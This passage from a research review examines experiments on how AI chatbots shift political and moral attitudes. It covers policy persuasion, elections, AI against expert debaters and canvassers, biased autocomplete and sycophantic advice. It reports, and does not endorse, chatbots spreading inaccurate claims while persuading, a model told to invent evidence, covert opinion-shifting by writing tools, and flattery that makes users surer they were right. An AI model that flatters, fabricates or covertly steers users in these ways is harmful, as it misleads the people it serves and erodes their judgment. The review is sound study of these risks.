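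These are the largest figures in the paper and among the least certain. In the second study, groups of about 700 people had margins of error of roughly 1.3 points. A group of 500 would therefore have a margin of about 1.6 points, and the subgroup that disagreed would have a wider one. The 500 conversations also came from a mixture of conditions rather than from a single system built and tested as a whole.

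### What made a chatbot more persuasive

The researchers varied the chatbots in several ways at once, with these results:

| Change | Extra effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in the initial training, all models | 1.59 |
| The same, only models to which the researchers gave identical further training | 1.83 |
| The same, only models with their developer's own further training | 0.32 (not significant) |
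| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.50 |
| Selecting the most persuasive of several replies, open models | 2.32 |
| The same, developers' finished models | 0.63 |
| Training on earlier persuasive conversations, open models | 0.26 (not significant) |
| Instructions to rely on facts and evidence, instead of only to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Information about the user | 0.43 |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message, GPT-4o | 2.94 |
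| Conversation instead of a 200-word message, GPT-4.5 | 3.60 |

Increasing a model's scale, measured by the computation used in its initial training, made it more persuasive when the researchers held everything else constant. Among finished commercial models, post-training, which developers do after the initial training, seems to matter more than scale. The newer of the two GPT-4o versions was 3.5 points more persuasive than the older one, though they are probably about equal in scale. OpenAI has not disclosed what it changed between them, so the comparison doesn't show which part of the post-training was responsible.

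The method of selecting replies used a reward model, a second AI model that scores the first one's output. Hackenburg and colleagues trained theirs on 56,283 conversations from the first study to predict how much a user's attitude would change. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score. Hackenburg and colleagues report in their preprint that this raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, roughly the level of GPT-4o.

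Giving the chatbot information about the user in advance added less than half a point, even when it covered age, party, education and the person's written reasons. This is compatible with the conspiracy experiments, where replies to a person's own reasons seemed to matter, because a chatbot without this information could still answer objections that participants raised during the conversation.

Conversation itself added about half as much again to the effect of a written message, which was 6.1 points for GPT-4o and 6.9 for GPT-4.5. (The paper puts the gain for GPT-4o at 41 per cent, but its own figures give 48.)

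The comparison of instructions is the most informative result for moral attitudes. Moral reframing, in which the chatbot was told to find out which moral values the user held and show how the policy served them, persuaded people significantly less than the bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. So did deep canvassing, in which the chatbot first draws out the user's views at length. Instructions to supply facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points against 8.3 for the bare instruction. These results do not show that moral arguments are weak in general. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that people may find such appeals less convincing from an AI than from a person. Moral reframing also does not try to change the user's values, only her view of which policy they support.

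To see why facts worked, the researchers counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Across the different instructions, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. The number of claims explained 44 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness between experimental conditions, and 75 per cent among the developers' finished models. The 500 most persuasive conversations contained 22.5 claims on average, compared with 5.6 overall. At 0.30 points each, the 17 extra claims would account for about 5 of the 6.5 points by which those conversations exceeded the average.

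That calculation assumes that the claims themselves persuaded people. The researchers randomised the instructions, not the number of claims, and the instructions to use facts also told the chatbot to correct misconceptions, cite experts and build a logical case. The chatbot may have persuaded people by sounding knowledgeable or reasoning more clearly, and the number of claims may have risen as a side effect. Still, the pattern is consistent with the conspiracy experiments, where attempts to persuade without evidence or reasoning had no detectable effect.

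### More claims, less accuracy

A version of GPT-4o with web search rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100. On a sample of 198 messages, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with the average rating from two professional fact-checkers. The paper counts any claim rated above 50 as accurate, which is a generous threshold, and 81 per cent of the claims met it.

Most of the conditions that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. For GPT-4.5, the share dropped from 70 to 56 per cent in one study and from 82 to 72 per cent in another. The newer GPT-4o was also about 13 percentage points less accurate than the older one. Selecting persuasive replies reduced the open models' accuracy by only about 2 percentage points.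 In the 500 most persuasive conversations, 30 per cent of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average.

The false claims may not have made the chatbots more persuasive. A chatbot that must produce 25 facts in a few minutes may run out of good ones and start making mistakes. Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether false claims help by telling one model to invent evidence whenever a lie would persuade better than the truth. The model became no more persuasive, but the test was weak because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Better evidence comes from comparing conditions with the same total number of claims. Those with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive in any of the studies, and in some they were less persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, a senior author, told Science News (*Chatbots spewing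 facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*).

If evidence moved people, some participants will have learned something true and others will have come away misinformed, and both would have moved in the same direction on the attitude scale. An average conversation contained about six checkable claims, of which roughly one was inaccurate. In the most persuasive conversations, about seven out of 22 were inaccurate.

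True claims can also mislead when they all favour one side. A chatbot told to build support for high-speed rail can list accurate benefits and never mention the cost. In *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary on the results, Argyle observes that the democratic ideal of the better argument requires reliable information about many positions. These chatbots were told to present only one position.

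Participants rated how much they had learned, and the instructions that led to higher ratings also led to more persuasion. But these ratings don't settle whether participants actually learned, because people who have just heard many statistics stated confidently may feel informed whether or not the statistics are right. A short factual test on the policy, before and after the conversation, would have measured learning better, but the researchers did not include one.

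### What remained after a month

Only the first study had a follow-up. Its participants could have two conversations. The first was about one of ten policies, and the second, always with GPT-4o, was about one of the wider set. The retention figures cover people, including members of the control group, whose conversation or text came from GPT-4o and who answered both immediately and a month later.

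| Treatment | Effect right after | Effect one month later (95 per cent interval) | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| First conversation | 8.80 | 3.17 (2.14 to 4.19) | 36% |
| Second conversation | 8.99 | 3.75 (2.88 to 4.62) | 42% |
| 200-word message | 6.05 | 3.00 (1.51 to 4.50) | 50% |

The paper's test statistics imply that these analyses include about 7,060 people for the first conversation and the message together, and 19,070 for the second conversation, about two-thirds of those who qualified in each case. If the effect had disappeared among the missing third, about 2.1 points of the first conversation's effect and 2.5 of the second's would remain. The two percentages also come largely from the same people, so they are not independent evidence.

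The follow-up also undermines one of the paper's main findings. Among people who answered twice, the conversation initially shifted attitudes 2.75 points more than the written message did. A month later the difference was 0.17 points, a statistically significant decline (*p* = 0.019). The interval around the message's later effect is wide enough that conversation may still have had a modest advantage, but the best estimate is that talking with GPT-4o had a larger effect at first and about the same effect as a short text a month later. The paper's main text compares the two only right after the experiment.

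One possible reason is that part of the immediate effect came from politeness, or from a wish to be consistent with concessions made minutes earlier. Another is that people forget the extra details from a conversation and remember only the main argument, which the short message also contained.

The effects on policy attitudes also faded faster than those on conspiracy beliefs, where most of the effect remained after two months. People constantly encounter news and arguments about taxes or immigration, which may pull them back toward their earlier views. Someone who has given up a 9/11 conspiracy theory may seldom hear it defended again. Participants in the conspiracy experiments also chose the theory themselves, whereas the British studies assigned the policy at random, and it was often one that participants may never have thought about. No experiment has separated these explanations.

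The study had only one follow-up, so it cannot show whether the remaining 3 to 4 points would last or keep fading. Nobody measured how much of the effect persisted for the more persuasive systems in the later studies. If 36 to 42 per cent of the 15.9-point effect survived a month, about 6 or 7 points would remain. But what happened to the conversation's early advantage is a reason to doubt that a larger immediate effect means a proportionally larger effect later.

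### Elections and a vote on psychedelics

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments conducted during the 2024 American presidential, 2025 Canadian federal and 2025 Polish presidential election campaigns. The experiments randomly assigned people to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates. According to the abstract, the conversations shifted candidate preference more than television-style video advertising typically does.

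The researchers also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between a candidate's support among people whose chatbot argued for that candidate and among people whose chatbot argued for the opponent.

| Election | Candidate | Difference in support | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Kamala Harris | 3.1 | 1.8 to 4.4 |
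| United States | Donald Trump | 2.2 | 1.0 to 3.4 |
| Canada | Mark Carney | 8.4 | 5.1 to 11.8 |
| Canada | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 | 6.7 to 12.9 |
| Poland | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 | 4.5 to 14.4 |
| Poland | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 | 2.2 to 10.3 |

As in the trolley experiments, these gaps combine shifts in opposite directions. About 2 per cent more Americans intended to vote for Harris after a conversation in her favour than before it, and 1.4 per cent more intended to vote for Trump after one in his. The analysis of vote choice was exploratory in the United States and Poland, so it deserves somewhat less weight than the planned analysis of candidate preference.

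Rand told Scientific American that the findings contradict the common view that it is extremely hard to change people's minds about politics. The American figures only partly support his claim. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which voters were easier to persuade about candidates they knew less about, and most Americans probably already knew a lot about Trump in 2024. If the same holds for moral questions, a chatbot should have less influence on a familiar dispute such as abortion than on one that most people have never considered.

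Using facts again made the chatbots more persuasive, though less consistently than in Britain. In Canada, forbidding the chatbot to use facts cut its effect on support for Poilievre by 6.9 points, to about 3. The same restriction did not significantly change the effect on support for Carney, or on vote choice in Poland. The two sides' chatbots shifted users' attitudes even though they were not equally accurate. Nature Asia (2025) quotes a commentary by Vargiu and Nai, who warn that the models spread "uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful".

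About a third of the persuasive effect in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* lasted more than a month, according to a summary on Fabio Giglietto's website. That is close to the 36 and 42 per cent in Britain, although the experiments differed in country, subject, models and what participants knew. According to Nature Asia, people in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, whereas the British chatbots concealed this aim. Knowing this evidently does not make people immune to persuasion. Outside a paid study, though, people could end the conversation, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many would choose to sit through a long political argument dense with facts.

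A fourth experiment by Lin and colleagues concerned a question with more moral content, a 2024 Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise and regulate psychedelics. Conversations with a chatbot shifted participants' support for the measure, which they rated from 0 to 100. As with divorce, evidence could persuade opponents who fear harms such as accidents or addiction, but not those who think taking drugs is wrong in itself. Before the conversation, participants also said how far drugs in general should be legal. A change in that answer would be better evidence of a moral shift than a change in support for one measure, because evidence about psychedelics has little bearing on heroin.

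### Were moral issues harder to shift?

Some of the 707 British statements also raise moral questions. One of the ten in the first conversation proposed stripping British citizenship from minors who leave to join terrorist organisations. Another proposed ending the rule that restricts certain benefits to a family's first two children. The wider set covered refugee resettlement, prison reform, drug policy, religious freedom and protection against discrimination. Assisted dying is not among the ten statements or the 90 sub-topics the paper lists for the wider set, but some of the other statements came from YouGov polls on hundreds of further topics, which may have included it.

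Hackenburg and colleagues do not report effects by issue or by topic, so we cannot tell from their results whether moral views shifted less than views on, say, rail investment. Estimates for individual issues would be too noisy to compare, because if participants were spread evenly over the 697 statements, each statement would have about 100 treated people but only about eight in the control group.

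Analyzing issues in groups is more promising. If independent raters picked out 50 clearly moral statements, that group would include about 5,000 treated participants and nearly 400 controls. Judging by the precision of the published estimates, the margin of error for the group's effect would be about 1.5 points, small enough to tell whether attitudes on moral issues moved by 9 points, like the rest, or by only half as much.

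Even then, the ratings would be an imperfect measure of moral attitudes. None of the three questions asked whether a policy was right or wrong, and one asked only whether it would have good consequences. If the three ratings count equally, a 27-point rise in expected benefits would raise the combined score by 9 points even if the other two ratings stayed the same. A participant could therefore score higher after becoming convinced that stripping young recruits of citizenship prevents attacks, while still thinking it wrong to do that to a child.

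## AI against expert persuaders, and what remained later

The British policy studies did not show whether a skilled person could have moved opinions as far as the chatbots did. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this in four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. Right after the conversations, AI had moved opinions further than champion debaters and professional fundraisers had. Five to ten months later, only about a seventh of AI's effect remained.

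### Debaters, canvassers and tournament winners

The experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026. In three of them, participants rated one of ten British policy statements from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with an AI or a human who argued for the statement, and rated it again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. An active control group chatted with GPT-4o about a non-political topic. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and participants could return for up to five sessions, each on a different policy.

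The AI side consisted of six models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The researchers told them to persuade by providing information, the approach that had worked best in the earlier British studies. Regression to the mean affected all groups alike, as it had in those studies.

The humans had money at stake and, in most cases, time to prepare. The researchers recruited 132 ordinary online workers as a baseline. They also held a four-round persuasion tournament among 1,154 such workers and invited roughly the best tenth to compete against AI. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the ten policy statements and did about eight hours of paid research. The 19 canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations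 in their careers. The best persuader in every group except the baseline group won £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points (95 per cent interval) | AI's lead over them, in points (95 per cent interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
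| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 (7.7 to 11.8) | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

AI's effect compared with the control group was therefore about 13 points. Skill clearly helped the humans, since tournament winners and debaters did much better than ordinary workers. But in the first two experiments, none of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders was higher than AI's. The best individual, a coached debater, reached 9.9 points.

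Having to write may have put some of the humans at a disadvantage. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people might persuade better in speech or face to face, where they can build rapport, but also cite studies in which video was little more persuasive than text. The experiments show that AI was more persuasive in typed conversation, which is how most people use chatbots.

Among participants who initially opposed a policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking with humans, depending on the group. AI did not persuade all of that 48 per cent, because some people who start just below the midpoint will finish above it through regression to the mean alone. This happens whoever they talk to, so it cannot explain AI's lead over the humans, which averaged 16.5 percentage points (95 per cent interval 12.9 to 20.1).

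Several of the ten policies raise moral questions. One would allow doctors to help patients end their lives, despite the risk that some would feel pushed into it. Others concerned immigration and the return of objects taken from other countries. AI had a significant lead over humans on every policy, from 3.0 to 9.6 points, so its advantage was not confined to technical matters such as the state pension age. But the size of the lead on an issue does not show how easily opinions on it change.

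### Speed, length and the number of facts

In the first experiment, the debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words. AI began its reply in less than a second and wrote 294 words on average. The researchers therefore asked whether AI argued better or just wrote more, and tried to reduce these differences by changing the conditions for both the debaters and AI.

The researchers first coached 43 of the debaters for eight hours. The debaters could practise against the AI, read its instructions, and see how far each of their conversations had moved the other person and what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19 per cent more words per message and made 54 per cent more checkable claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance (95 per cent interval −0.5 to 2.5).

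The researchers then delayed the AI's messages by an average of about 92 seconds and adjusted its instructions each day so that its messages were about as long, on average, as the debaters'. The AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The slowed AI still had more chances to speak, because its conversations ran for 6.4 turns, against 4.7 with the coached debaters.

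This is good evidence that AI's lead depended on how much it could write in the time. The researchers changed length and speed together, so the test doesn't show which mattered more. They favour an explanation based on information. The limits cut the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to about 12, and participants' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned fell by about 12 points each. Their ratings of how well the partner understood them fell about half as far. Across all the groups, human and AI, the number of claims predicted 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect.

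But the number of claims cannot be the whole explanation. The reported increase implies that the debaters made about three claims per conversation before coaching and between four and five afterwards. The slowed AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Cutting AI's claims to a third reduced its effect by 4.2 points. If equal proportional changes in claims had equal effects, the slowed AI should have beaten the coached debaters by about 3.6 points, which is well outside the interval. With the slowed AI included, the study's own regression also estimates that humans were 1.4 points ahead of AI at an equal number of claims, though this difference narrowly misses statistical significance (*p* = 0.07). The debaters may have chosen their facts better, or used more of their words for reasoning.

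Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026) quotes the psychologist Tom Stafford, who thinks it is a good sign for human reasonableness that facts persuade people. It is a better sign than being persuaded by flattery, but how good depends on whether the facts are accurate. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, some of the models were more accurate than the humans and others were far less so.

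### Money for Save the Children

The fourth experiment measured how much of their £1 bonus participants gave to the charity Save the Children after talking with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers' firm, AppcoUK, had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The researchers told the AI to give concrete facts about what an individual donation achieves.

Compared with an unrelated conversation, talking with AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, more than three times the 6.6 pence increase from talking with a canvasser. That ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect is small and imprecisely estimated. An earlier version of the paper gave increases of 17.2 pence for AI and 6.4 pence for the canvassers, with an interval for the canvassers from 0.0 to 12.8. The difference between the two was more certain, at 10.8 pence with an interval from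 6.4 to 15.1. In that version, the share of people who gave something was 6 percentage points higher with AI than with the canvassers, and those who gave also gave more.

Giving to a children's charity is a morally relevant act, and because real money was involved, it is harder to dismiss the result as people answering a questionnaire politely. Hackenburg and colleagues had reason to doubt that AI's lead would extend to behaviour, because earlier research had found that AI's effects on attitudes and on actions can be unrelated, and that conversations dense with information are less effective at getting people to take political action.

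The donations do not show that anyone's moral attitudes changed, however. A donor who already thought it good to help poor children may have learned that a small gift achieves more than she had assumed, or the conversation may have led her step by step to a commitment. Participants' ratings partly fit the second explanation. AI scored higher than the canvassers on all seven persuasive techniques that the researchers asked about, with its largest leads in helping people form a concrete plan to give and in building up from small commitments to larger ones. Both techniques can lead someone to donate without changing their view of charity. But the ratings are impressions that participants reported afterward, and the researchers did not vary the techniques at random.

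The sum was also small and came from a bonus that participants had just received. It is not yet known how AI would compare with canvassers in asking people for a monthly payment from their salary.

### What was left after five to ten months

In September 2026, the researchers recontacted the participants in the three policy experiments. The delay ranged from five to ten months, with a median of ten.

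| Persuader | Effect right after, in points | Effect at the follow-up, in points | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 (95 per cent interval 0.4 to 3.3) | about 14% |
| Humans | 7.3 | 0.4 | about 5% |

This is the paper's most important result for estimating lasting influence. Dividing the ends of AI's interval by 12.9 implies that between 3 and 26 per cent of the effect remained, so even the highest plausible value is below the 36 to 42 per cent that remained after one month in the earlier British studies. The researchers preregistered the original experiments but not the follow-up, and the interval only narrowly excludes zero (it implies a *p*-value of about 0.01). The evidence that the effect shrank greatly is therefore much stronger than the evidence that some of it survived.

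AI's lead over humans also shrank, from 5.6 points to 1.5. The retention figures are weak evidence that AI's influence lasts longer. If people had retained the humans' influence at the same rate as AI's, the humans' later effect would have been 1.0 point instead of 0.4, and that difference of 0.6 is small compared with the margin of error on AI's own estimate, which is about 1.5. As with the written messages in the earlier studies, a large advantage right after the conversation was a poor predictor of the advantage months later.

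The follow-up included 2,782 people, 69 per cent of the 4,055 in the main analysis of the three experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues reweighted the answers to adjust for differences between people who returned and those who did not, and calculated bounds on how much dropout could affect the results. Reweighting can correct only for characteristics that the researchers recorded, so it may not account for people who stayed away because a chatbot had annoyed them.

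If AI had no remaining effect on the 31 per cent who dropped out, its average effect on everyone would be roughly 1.3 points instead of 1.9. For the average to be zero, AI would have to have moved those people about 4 points in the opposite direction, which seems unlikely. The study's design also somewhat reduces the risk of bias from dropout. Participants had about four conversations each, and the researchers assigned a partner at random each time, so many participants talked with AI about one policy and served as a control for another. When one of them failed to return, both the AI group and the control group lost data.

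The people from the donation experiment made a new decision about giving roughly four and a half months after their conversation, and the researchers detected no effect on it. This suggests that the conversation mostly influenced one decision and did not make people much more generous in the long term. It does not show that the effect on giving faded faster than the effect on attitudes. If 14 per cent of the original 21.3 pence effect had survived, 3 pence would remain. The margin of error for AI's effect was about 6 pence in the earlier version's analysis of the original experiment, so a follow-up of similar precision would probably have missed an effect that small.

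### How to read a shift of 1.9 points

If the effect on attitudes really lasted, it suggests that participants had not only been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. Few people would remember after ten months which side a conversation partner had taken on the two-child benefit cap, let alone feel obliged to agree. The conversations probably left some people with a fact, an argument or simply a different opinion.

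The average does not show how many people kept some of the change. Everyone may have kept about a seventh of it, in which case few would notice any difference in their views. Or one person in seven may have kept all of it while the rest returned to their original views. Researchers could distinguish these cases by comparing how much individual changes varied in the AI and control groups, although random variation in people's answers would make a small group of lasting converts hard to find. Either way, probably only a minority of the 48 per cent of opponents who had come to support a policy still did so because of the conversation.

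A single follow-up also cannot show that the 1.9 points are a residue. The delay before the follow-up varied, but comparing people questioned after five months with those questioned after ten would not cleanly show how the effect declined. The five-month group had taken part in a later experiment, with different models and human persuaders.

Every participant was also paid to talk with a partner who was trying to persuade them, so the 1.9 points should not be treated as the lasting effect of AI on the public. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that success in these studies does not translate into real-world influence. He points to the American midterm elections of November 2026, in which Republicans paid for about 90 per cent of the AI-generated advertising and then did worse than the polls had predicted.

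That is weak evidence about conversations, since people can't converse with advertisements and polls can be wrong for many reasons. In a more relevant example of his, a campaign used chatbots to text with voters, and only 1.7 per cent of those it contacted replied. An effect of 13 points on those who replied would average about 0.2 points across everyone contacted, before any fading.

However, people who use chatbots every day do not need to answer a campaign's message, and a single conversation is weak evidence of what many months of use might do. Small influences could accumulate, or they could be too weak to matter even when repeated. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found the latter in a field experiment where covert persuasion moved attitudes by only 0.034 standard deviations.

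## Influence without a persuasive purpose, and influence repeated over weeks

The experiments described so far mostly gave people one session with a chatbot that researchers had told to persuade or advise. In ordinary use, people usually want help with something else, such as an essay or a quarrel with a sister, and they come back day after day. There is good evidence that AI can influence people during such tasks, at least in the short term. It is much less clear whether this influence builds up with repetition, because the studies that lasted for days or weeks mostly tracked how people felt about the chatbot and included hardly any questions about moral attitudes.

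### Suggestions that appear while people write

Autocomplete tools suggest how a sentence might continue, and the writer can accept or ignore the suggestion. In an early experiment, more than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that people whose AI assistant was biased for or against social media were twice as likely as unaided writers to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant. They were also more likely to say they held that opinion.

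*Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, *Science Advances*, March 2026) reports two experiments, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. One group wrote unaided. A second group saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model set up to favour such tests, and could insert them by pressing the tab key. A third group read a list of the model's arguments and then wrote without suggestions. Afterwards, everyone gave their opinion on testing among questions on unrelated topics, which helped to hide the study's purpose.

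On a scale from 1 to 5, people who had seen the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than the unaided writers. That is up to 12 points on a 0–100 scale, somewhat more than the average shift after a conversation in the British policy studies. The list of arguments had a smaller effect, so the suggestions did more than pass on information, though people may have skimmed the list, whereas the suggestions kept appearing as they wrote.

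Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30 per cent who accepted none of the suggested words. This group selected itself, so comparing it with all the unaided writers is not a randomised test. But it probably contained a larger share of opponents of testing, in which case the comparison would understate the AI's influence on the group.

In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people some weeks before the writing task. Each participant then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4 supplied suggestions that leaned conservative or liberal depending on the topic. Opinions moved towards the AI's side, but not in the control group. Regression to the mean can't explain the shift, because its direction depended on the topic and not on anyone's first answer.

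The death penalty and voting rights are policy questions that many people decide on moral grounds. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the AI completed a sentence with the claim that the death penalty violates the Eighth Amendment, which prohibits cruel and unusual punishment. This is a legal argument that uses a moral term, so a reader could not tell from a changed answer whether the writer had come to think executions wrong or only unconstitutional. Dolan gives no separate figures for the four topics, and opinions about fracking may have moved more than opinions about executions.

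The researchers told some participants before the task that the tool was biased and told others right after it. They expected these warnings to reduce the shift, but neither did. If the four groups were about equal in size, each had about 270 people, which is probably enough to detect a warning that halved the effect but not one that cut it by a quarter. About three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that the tool had influenced them. People in the trolley experiments were similarly poor at noticing the effect of advice.

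Williams-Ceci offers three possible explanations. People may adjust their opinion to fit what they have just written, because inconsistency is uncomfortable. They may infer their opinion from their own text, much as a reader would. Or the suggestions may keep one side's arguments fresh in their minds. This last effect would probably wear off quickly, while someone who has concluded that she opposes the death penalty might go on opposing it. The experiments could not distinguish between the explanations, and they measured only short-term effects.

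Nobody argued with these participants, but the researchers chose which side the suggestions favoured. A commercial writing assistant may also favour one side of some issues, though probably less strongly and less consistently. The half-point shift therefore shows what a biased tool can do, but is little evidence of how far existing tools have changed anyone's attitudes.

### Chatbots that take the user's side

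Sycophancy is the tendency of AI systems to flatter users or agree with them too readily. Training a model on users' approval can encourage it, even if developers don't intend it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examines how sycophancy affects people's judgment of their own conduct.

The researchers first measured how often models side with users. They collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only posts for which the verdict had gone against the poster. The 11 language models they tested took the poster's side in an average of 51 per cent of them. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), which describes the version later published in *Science*, reports that across these posts and general requests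 for advice, the models endorsed users "49% more often than humans". This appears to mean percentage points. The preprint gives gaps of 47 and 51 points for the two sets, and a relative increase can't be calculated for the Reddit posts because the selection made the human rate zero.

Two randomised experiments followed. In one, 804 people imagined they had written one of four such posts and read an AI reply that either supported or criticised them. In the other, 800 people talked with GPT-4o for eight rounds about a real conflict from their own lives. The researchers told one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Participants then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to make amends by apologising, improving the situation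 or changing their own behaviour. The table shows how the group with the flattering AI differed from the group with the critical one.

| Rating | Conflict | Difference on the 1–7 scale (95 per cent interval) | Same difference on a 0–100 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction of having been right | Imagined | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | +34.5 |
| Conviction of having been right | Real | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) | +17.2 |
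| Willingness to make amends | Imagined | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) | −22.3 |
| Willingness to make amends | Real | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) | −8.2 |

For the real conflicts, the intervals imply a Cohen's *d* of roughly 0.6 for conviction and 0.3 for willingness to make amends. The *Science* version has more participants. Fortune (2026) reports 1,605 for the imagined conflicts and 800 for the real ones, which suggests that the researchers added an experiment with about 800 people. The Decoder reports that conviction was 43 to 62 per cent higher with the flattering AI in the imagined conflicts and 25 per cent higher in the real ones.

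These percentages are easy to misread because they depend on where the rating scale starts. Michigan Public's *Sycophantic AI flatters and suggests you are not to blame* (2026) describes people as "25% more convinced that they were right". That figure compares average ratings of about 5.2 and 4.2 on a scale that starts at 1. On a scale from 0 to 6, the same answers would give an increase of 33 per cent.

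A judgment that one's own act was right is a moral attitude, so these experiments address the question more directly than most research on everyday use of AI. But it concerns a single act. Someone may decide she was right to leave her sister off a guest list and still think it generally wrong to exclude relatives. Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, told Stanford University that sycophancy makes users "more morally dogmatic". The experiments support a narrower claim, since they measured verdicts on one conflict each and did not test whether people became more rigid about other moral questions.

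The larger difficulty is that the comparison chatbot condemned everyone rather than staying neutral, including participants whose real conflicts were ambiguous and who may have done little wrong. Participants also gave their ratings only after the conversation. The gap between the groups therefore combines the effect of flattery with that of criticism, like the gaps between people who received opposite advice on the trolley problem.

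*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a flattering chatbot with a neutral one that presented several perspectives without taking sides. In a preregistered experiment with 1,099 people, those who discussed a conflict once with the flattering chatbot did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who used the neutral one. In a separate three-week experiment, users of the flattering chatbot felt more certain of their views than users of a chatbot that challenged them, but not significantly more certain than users of the neutral one.

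Both results suggest that criticism produced part of the gap that Cheng and colleagues found. They are not conclusive, because people can become surer that they were right without blaming the other person more. The comparison with a critical chatbot is also still relevant to people who turn to AI instead of a friend who would have told them they were wrong.

People also liked being flattered. In both preprint experiments, participants rated the flattering replies about 9 per cent higher in quality and said they were more likely to use that AI again. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try unlabelled flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots, 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the flattering one. Users may therefore expose themselves to more of this influence than an experimenter would assign them.

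On public moral questions, flattery would often push people in opposite directions. A chatbot that agrees with everyone would make both opponents and defenders of factory farming surer of their views. Ibrahim and colleagues cite earlier work in which a single conversation with a sycophantic AI left people with more extreme political views. These opposing shifts would largely cancel out in a survey average. In personal conflicts, the influence pushes people in the same direction, since nearly every user is told she was right.

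### Conversations over days and weeks

Repeated exposure to an AI's answers can change people's judgments in simpler tasks. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged on each of 300 trials whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their own answer on about 33 per cent of the trials where the AI disagreed, and almost never when it agreed. The researchers conclude that working with the biased AI increased people's own bias. But this was a perceptual task with quick trials and no arguments, so it gives little idea of how repeated conversations about right and wrong would affect people.

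The three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues is closer to everyday use. They randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to a control group without AI. The chatbot groups discussed personal matters such as relationships, careers and habits every other day.

Of the measures taken at each session, only the feeling of being understood by the AI grew. It rose in the flattering and neutral groups, and faster in the flattering one, even though the chatbots retained nothing from earlier conversations. Mood and certainty stayed flat or declined slightly. People with the flattering chatbot also came closer than the neutral group to preferring AI over friends and family for advice, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale (*d* = 0.19). That difference appeared early and persisted, so three weeks of further conversations seem to have maintained it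 more than increased it.

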